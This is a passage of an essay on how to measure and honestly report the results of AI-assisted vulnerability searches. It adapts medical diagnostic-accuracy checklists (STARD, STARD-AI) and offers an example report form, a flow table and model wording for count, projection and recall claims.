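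Even a relative comparison needs many real cases. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* planned for more than 25,500 women to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase in sensitivity from 60% to 80%. The researchers expected only about 200 of them (0.8%) to have the disease. A team that finds ten vulnerabilities with one model and thirteen with another has very little evidence about which model is better.

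The same verifier can still treat the two models differently. If it was tuned on the old model's reports, it may reject the new model's reports more often because of how they describe a flaw. The separate samples of rejected reports would reveal this.

The team may also want to upgrade the verifier, since Mozilla found that a better model improved its whole pipeline, including the tests that demonstrate each bug. The team could then try all four combinations of old and new screening with old and new verification. In the two-year example, keeping the old verifier would have shown that the screening model was weaker, because it would have produced about 70 real findings instead of 84.

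The best way to compare years is to rerun the old pipeline on the new code. If the old model is no longer available, the team can run the new pipeline on the earlier year's saved code, relying mainly on planted flaws that the team has kept private.

### A one-page report

Medicine has a widely used checklist for reporting how accurate a test is. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every such study should include, from how the researchers chose the patients to who paid for the work. Every report should also have a diagram showing how many patients reached each stage. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents a version for AI with 18 new or modified items. The STARD-AI checklist includes software versions, the experience of the people who labeled the data, and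 whether outputs are available for an audit.

Most of these items also apply to vulnerability counts. The code takes the place of the patients, the pipeline is the test, and the second examination is the definitive diagnosis. A shortened form for the invented pipeline could look like the one below, which adds invented details where the example had none.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code examined | Version 4.2, all source files except bundled libraries; about 21,000 functions |
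| Pipeline | Model names and versions, prompts and budget, all fixed before the scan |
| Counting rule | One root cause counts once; it must break the project's security policy; expert verdicts apply until maintainers respond |
| Choice of items for expert review | All 130 candidates that passed verification |
| Choice of items for re-examination | All 88 confirmed findings, all 42 expert rejects, and a random 200 of the 870 verification rejects |
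| Information given to the second reviewers | Original screening reports and code, without earlier verdicts |
| Errors found | 4 of 88 confirmed findings false; 12 of 42 expert rejects real; 6 of 200 sampled verification rejects real, each with a working test |
| Undecided cases | None |
| Severity of the 84 real confirmed findings | 3 critical, 21 high, 40 medium, 20 low |
| Severity of the 18 real flaws found among rejects | 0 critical, 4 high, 8 medium, 6 low |
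| Planted test | Screening flagged 30 of 50; the whole pipeline reported 21 |
| Precision | 84 of 88, or 95.5% |
| Recall of the two filters | 69% (57% to 78%) |
| End-to-end recall | 41% (30% to 52%), or 21% (15% to 26%) if natural flaws are half as easy to flag |
| Sample sizes | Fixed before the scan |
| Records and funding | All candidates and verdicts stored for audit; the pipeline's developer paid for the study |

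A flow diagram or table goes with the form:

| Stage | Entering | Rejected or never flagged | Waiting | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | About 21,000 functions | About 20,000 functions | 0 | 1,000 candidates |
| Verification | 1,000 | 870 | 0 | 130 |
| Expert review | 130 | 42 | 0 | 88 |

In each row, the last three numbers should add up to the first. The "waiting" column keeps readers from mistaking unreviewed candidates for rejected ones. For Anthropic's November figures, it would contain the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed.

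The form gives counts as well as percentages so that readers can check the arithmetic. Cohen and colleagues note that researchers quite often miscalculate sensitivity and specificity. They also explain that a report should always say what the reviewers knew about earlier results, because that knowledge can make two tests appear to agree more than they do. If some cases remain undecided, the form should give worst-case bounds.

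An evaluation of an AI model can use nearly the same form. The model version and the set of conversations replace the code, and the automated judge replaces screening. Evaluators can sample unflagged conversations directly, so they may not need a planted test.

Publishing a form doesn't ensure that anyone fills it in. Bossuyt and colleagues report that after the first STARD checklist appeared in 2003, medical reports included only about 1.4 more of its items on average. A company paying for a vulnerability search could improve on this by making the completed form a condition of payment.

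### Wording for three kinds of claim

A team that has only expert verdicts can publish a count of confirmed findings:

> Our experts confirmed 88 vulnerabilities in version 4.2, counting each root cause once. We have not estimated how many others the code contains.

If the team has re-examined the 88, it should add that 84 appear to be real. It shouldn't call the confirmation share a "true positive rate" or describe the 88 as "the vulnerabilities in version 4.2".

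A projected total extends the results to candidates that nobody has re-examined. The team needs a random sample, or it must state what it is assuming about the rest:

> We estimate that our pipeline's 1,000 candidates included 122 real vulnerabilities (95% interval 108 to 148). To get this figure, we projected the results from a random sample of 200 rejects to all 870. The estimate excludes vulnerabilities that screening never flagged.

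If reviewers chose the sample by severity or convenience, the second sentence should say that the projection assumes the other candidates are similar to those sampled. The team should also report worst-case bounds instead of a confidence interval, because a confidence interval would not cover the error from an unrepresentative sample.

A recall claim needs evidence about flaws that never became candidates:

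> We estimate that the pipeline reported 41% of the vulnerabilities in version 4.2 (95% interval 30% to 52%). This assumes that screening flags natural flaws as often as it flagged the 50 we planted. If it flags natural flaws half as often, the estimate is 21%.

If a headline has room for only one number, the confirmed count is the safest choice, because the 41% could be badly misleading unless the assumption behind it is also stated.
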